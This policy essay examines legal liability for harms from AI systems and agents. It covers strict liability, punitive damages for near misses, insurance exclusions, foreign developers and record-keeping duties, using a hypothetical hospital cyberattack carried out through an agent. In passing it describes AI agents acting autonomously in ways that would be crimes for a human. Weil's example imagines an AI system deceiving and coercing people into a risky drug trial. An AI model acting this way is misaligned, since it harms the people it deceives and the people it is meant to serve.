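Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the Trump White House's former adviser on AI, think existing liability laws would work better than new regulation, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Stanciuc reports that Bessent told Congress in September that nothing would do more for safety than making AI's creators liable for their products.

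An earlier White House framework differed on misuse. According to The Fulcrum's summary, it said that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and that Congress should avoid open-ended liability. The two positions are compatible if officials mean that a company should pay when its own agent misbehaves, but not when a criminal uses the agent successfully. In that case, the liability the administration supports would not help the hospital.

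Existing law also has gaps for AI agents that act without criminal instructions. The hacking law requires intent, which is hard to attribute to software. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The hospital's attacker acted intentionally but has not been identified, so closing the gap for autonomous agents would leave much of the misuse problem unsolved.

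Weil favours strict liability for both kinds of harm. In Weil's view, a developer that doesn't pay for the risks it creates will take too many of them, much as a factory that doesn't pay for its pollution will emit too much. Strict liability would also reward a developer for inventing better precautions, whereas negligence would require only established ones. Weil also thinks strict liability is simpler for courts to apply. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil builds on this argument to call for three changes to the law.

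Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, also urged Congress to adopt strict liability at the September hearing. But he thought existing state law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could be useful in the meantime.

The argument that liability encourages developers to invent precautions is strongest in the paid-service version of the hospital case. A developer that had to pay for the hospital's loss might design a better way to recognise an attack split into innocent-looking requests, even if no competitor had one. A publisher of open weights could also look for better training methods, but it would pay for many attacks it had no way to stop.

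Chamber of Progress and TechNet, which represent technology companies, objected to a California bill that would stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted autonomously. They called it premature and said it would stifle innovation and increase liability. The bill was fairly modest, since it would remove one defense and not create strict liability. The Judiciary Committee had approved it by 12 votes to none, according to the California Assembly analysis that records the objections.

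*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, who argued that different liability rules in each state would put small developers at a disadvantage and that norms for AI were too new for courts to rely on existing tort law. A single federal rule would remove the differences between states. The newness of the norms is a good objection to negligence, which depends on them, but a weaker one to strict liability.

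Several Republican senators at the hearing were more concerned about falling behind China. Strict liability could make that problem worse if it applied only to companies an American court can reach. OpenAI said it wanted to work with Congress on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not commit to any particular liability rule.

Weil replies that strict liability would discourage a product only if its risks exceeded its benefits. Like Lichtman and Posner, Weil would use subsidies to reward developers for benefits they don't capture. But if a court overestimated how much a model contributed to attacks, or nobody paid the subsidy, strict liability could still push a worthwhile model off the market.

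### Punitive damages for near misses

Even the largest developer would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owed, if its model caused a big enough disaster. Weil writes in an essay for Noema that such a company has no further financial reason to care how much worse the disaster could be. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. No developer or plausible insurance policy could cover the damages.

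Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of a disaster before one happens. If a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

Weil imagines an AI system that recruits 100 people for a risky drug trial by deceiving and coercing them. Each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

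The same method could apply to misuse. Suppose a jury found that the developer's weak safeguards had created a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion attack on many hospitals and power companies at once. The expected cost would be $100 million, so the developer would owe the hospital $103 million. But if 20 hospitals sued over the same safeguards and each won the full $100 million for that risk, the developer would pay $2 billion for a $100 million risk. Courts would need to divide the $100 million among all the cases, including future ones.

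American courts would also resist awards of this size. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, as Weil acknowledges, and the Supreme Court has said that awards more than nine times the actual harm will rarely be constitutional. Nine times the hospital's loss is $27 million, and the punitive award in the drug trial would be 200 times the harm. Weil thinks courts or legislatures could remove the malice requirement, but the constitutional limit is harder to change.

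Nobody can estimate a 1 in 10,000 risk with much confidence. Weil replies that regulators face the same difficulty, and that a jury at least has the evidence from one failure. That is true, but a regulator can correct a bad estimate the next year, whereas a bad estimate in a lawsuit might bankrupt a company. Weil also concedes that the method fails if there are no smaller accidents as warnings, though small incidents are common for cyberattacks, at least.

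### Insurers' exclusions

Insurance can't make up for a company's lack of assets if the policy excludes the loss. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims involving generative AI. Insurers have reason to be nervous because, as Douglas explains in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, models can fail in unpredictable ways that make foreseeability and causation hard to judge.

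Misuse is also hard to insure because many claims could arrive at once. Insurers can cover house fires cheaply because few houses burn in the same week. If attackers used one model to exploit the same flaw in 1,000 hospitals, the losses could reach $3 billion within days. An insurer might respond by setting a low coverage limit, which would leave the largest attacks uncovered.

Whether the hospital's cyber insurance pays may depend on who attacked it. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required certain cyber policies sold in its market to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, which several governments attributed to Russia, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers. Some refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, almost six years after the attack. An exclusion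 written for cyberattacks might have protected the insurers. With such an exclusion in its policy, a hospital caught in a similar campaign could have to argue about who was responsible in order to collect.

A law could require developers' insurance to cover criminal misuse, whether or not a state was behind it. Insurers would then charge more or refuse to sell coverage unless the government agreed to cover losses above a certain amount. That arrangement would resemble the Price-Anderson Act, at least for the largest attacks.

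### Developers abroad

The AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to appoint an agent in the United States before making its system available there. An American hospital suing a Chinese developer could then serve legal papers on the agent instead of having them delivered in Beijing. But the agent would not have to hold any money, so the hospital could win its case and still collect nothing if the developer had no American assets.

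If a developer failed to appoint an agent, the attorney general could ask a court to stop it from deploying its system. This threat matters to a company selling a hosted service to Americans, but it matters less for model weights that people have already downloaded or can get from a site in another country.

Requiring foreign developers to buy insurance before selling to American customers would be more useful than an agent, because the insurer could hold assets in the United States. Many developers would probably comply to keep access to the market, but a volunteer who uploads a model under a nickname would not. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but admits this may not be feasible.

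Governments that misuse AI are even harder to deter. Weil (2024) notes in *The Limits of Liability* that they often have immunity from lawsuits and that officials care more about political consequences than damages. If the hospital's attacker worked for a foreign intelligence service, a judgment against the developer might improve its safeguards but would have very little effect on the service.

### A duty to keep records

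Damages give developers a reason to prevent attacks, and records can help police find the attacker. The Future of Life Institute's product bill would require developers to keep records, including logs of the model's behaviour, test results and incident reports, for at least six years after release. If a developer failed to produce them, a court could draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case.

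These records are mostly about whether the model was safe. The bill's list doesn't mention customers' names, payment details or login addresses, which the police would want first. A duty to identify users could add these details, but checking customers' identities would reduce their privacy.

Better records might deter attackers more than damages against a developer would. If they raised the chance of arrest from 0.3% to 3%, the expected punishment from a ten-year sentence would rise from 11 days in prison to about 110, and the expected financial loss for an attacker with $500,000 would rise from $1,500 to $15,000. A tenfold increase is optimistic, though, because attackers can use stolen accounts and some live in countries that won't arrest them. Even if the police caught this attacker, the hospital would still be at least $2.5 million short.

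Keeping every conversation for six years would sacrifice a lot of privacy for that benefit. A narrower duty could require developers to keep basic account details for everyone but full logs only for accounts that triggered a serious alert. If a service had 10 million accounts and flagged one in 1,000, it would keep full logs for 10,000 accounts. Most of those users might be innocent, but users of the other 9,990,000 accounts would have more privacy than if the service kept every conversation.

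The developer could also have a duty to warn the victim. Ohm told senators that no current law requires AI companies to report that hostile groups have exploited their most advanced models, 葉 reports. On 9 October the White House's AI task force told companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to Eastland, but it didn't specify a penalty. If the developer told the hospital within minutes that an agent was inside its network, staff might disconnect the computers that held patient records, which could help the hospital more than an arrest or a lawsuit two years later.

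In the open-weight version, the publisher has no account records to keep and no attack to report, so only the firm that rented out the computers could help. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would create a register of companies that sell agent software. People could use the register to establish that an agent has a human owner. It might help websites recognise honest agents, but the hospital's attacker would have no reason to join it.

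A developer that expects a lawsuit may be tempted to delete logs that could prove its carelessness. An adverse inference, in which the court presumes that missing records would have hurt the developer's case, removes much of that temptation. Courts would have to apply it carefully to open weights, because the publisher cannot log attacks that use the model on somebody else's computer. If a judge drew the inference anyway, the publisher would lose cases for lacking records it could never have kept.
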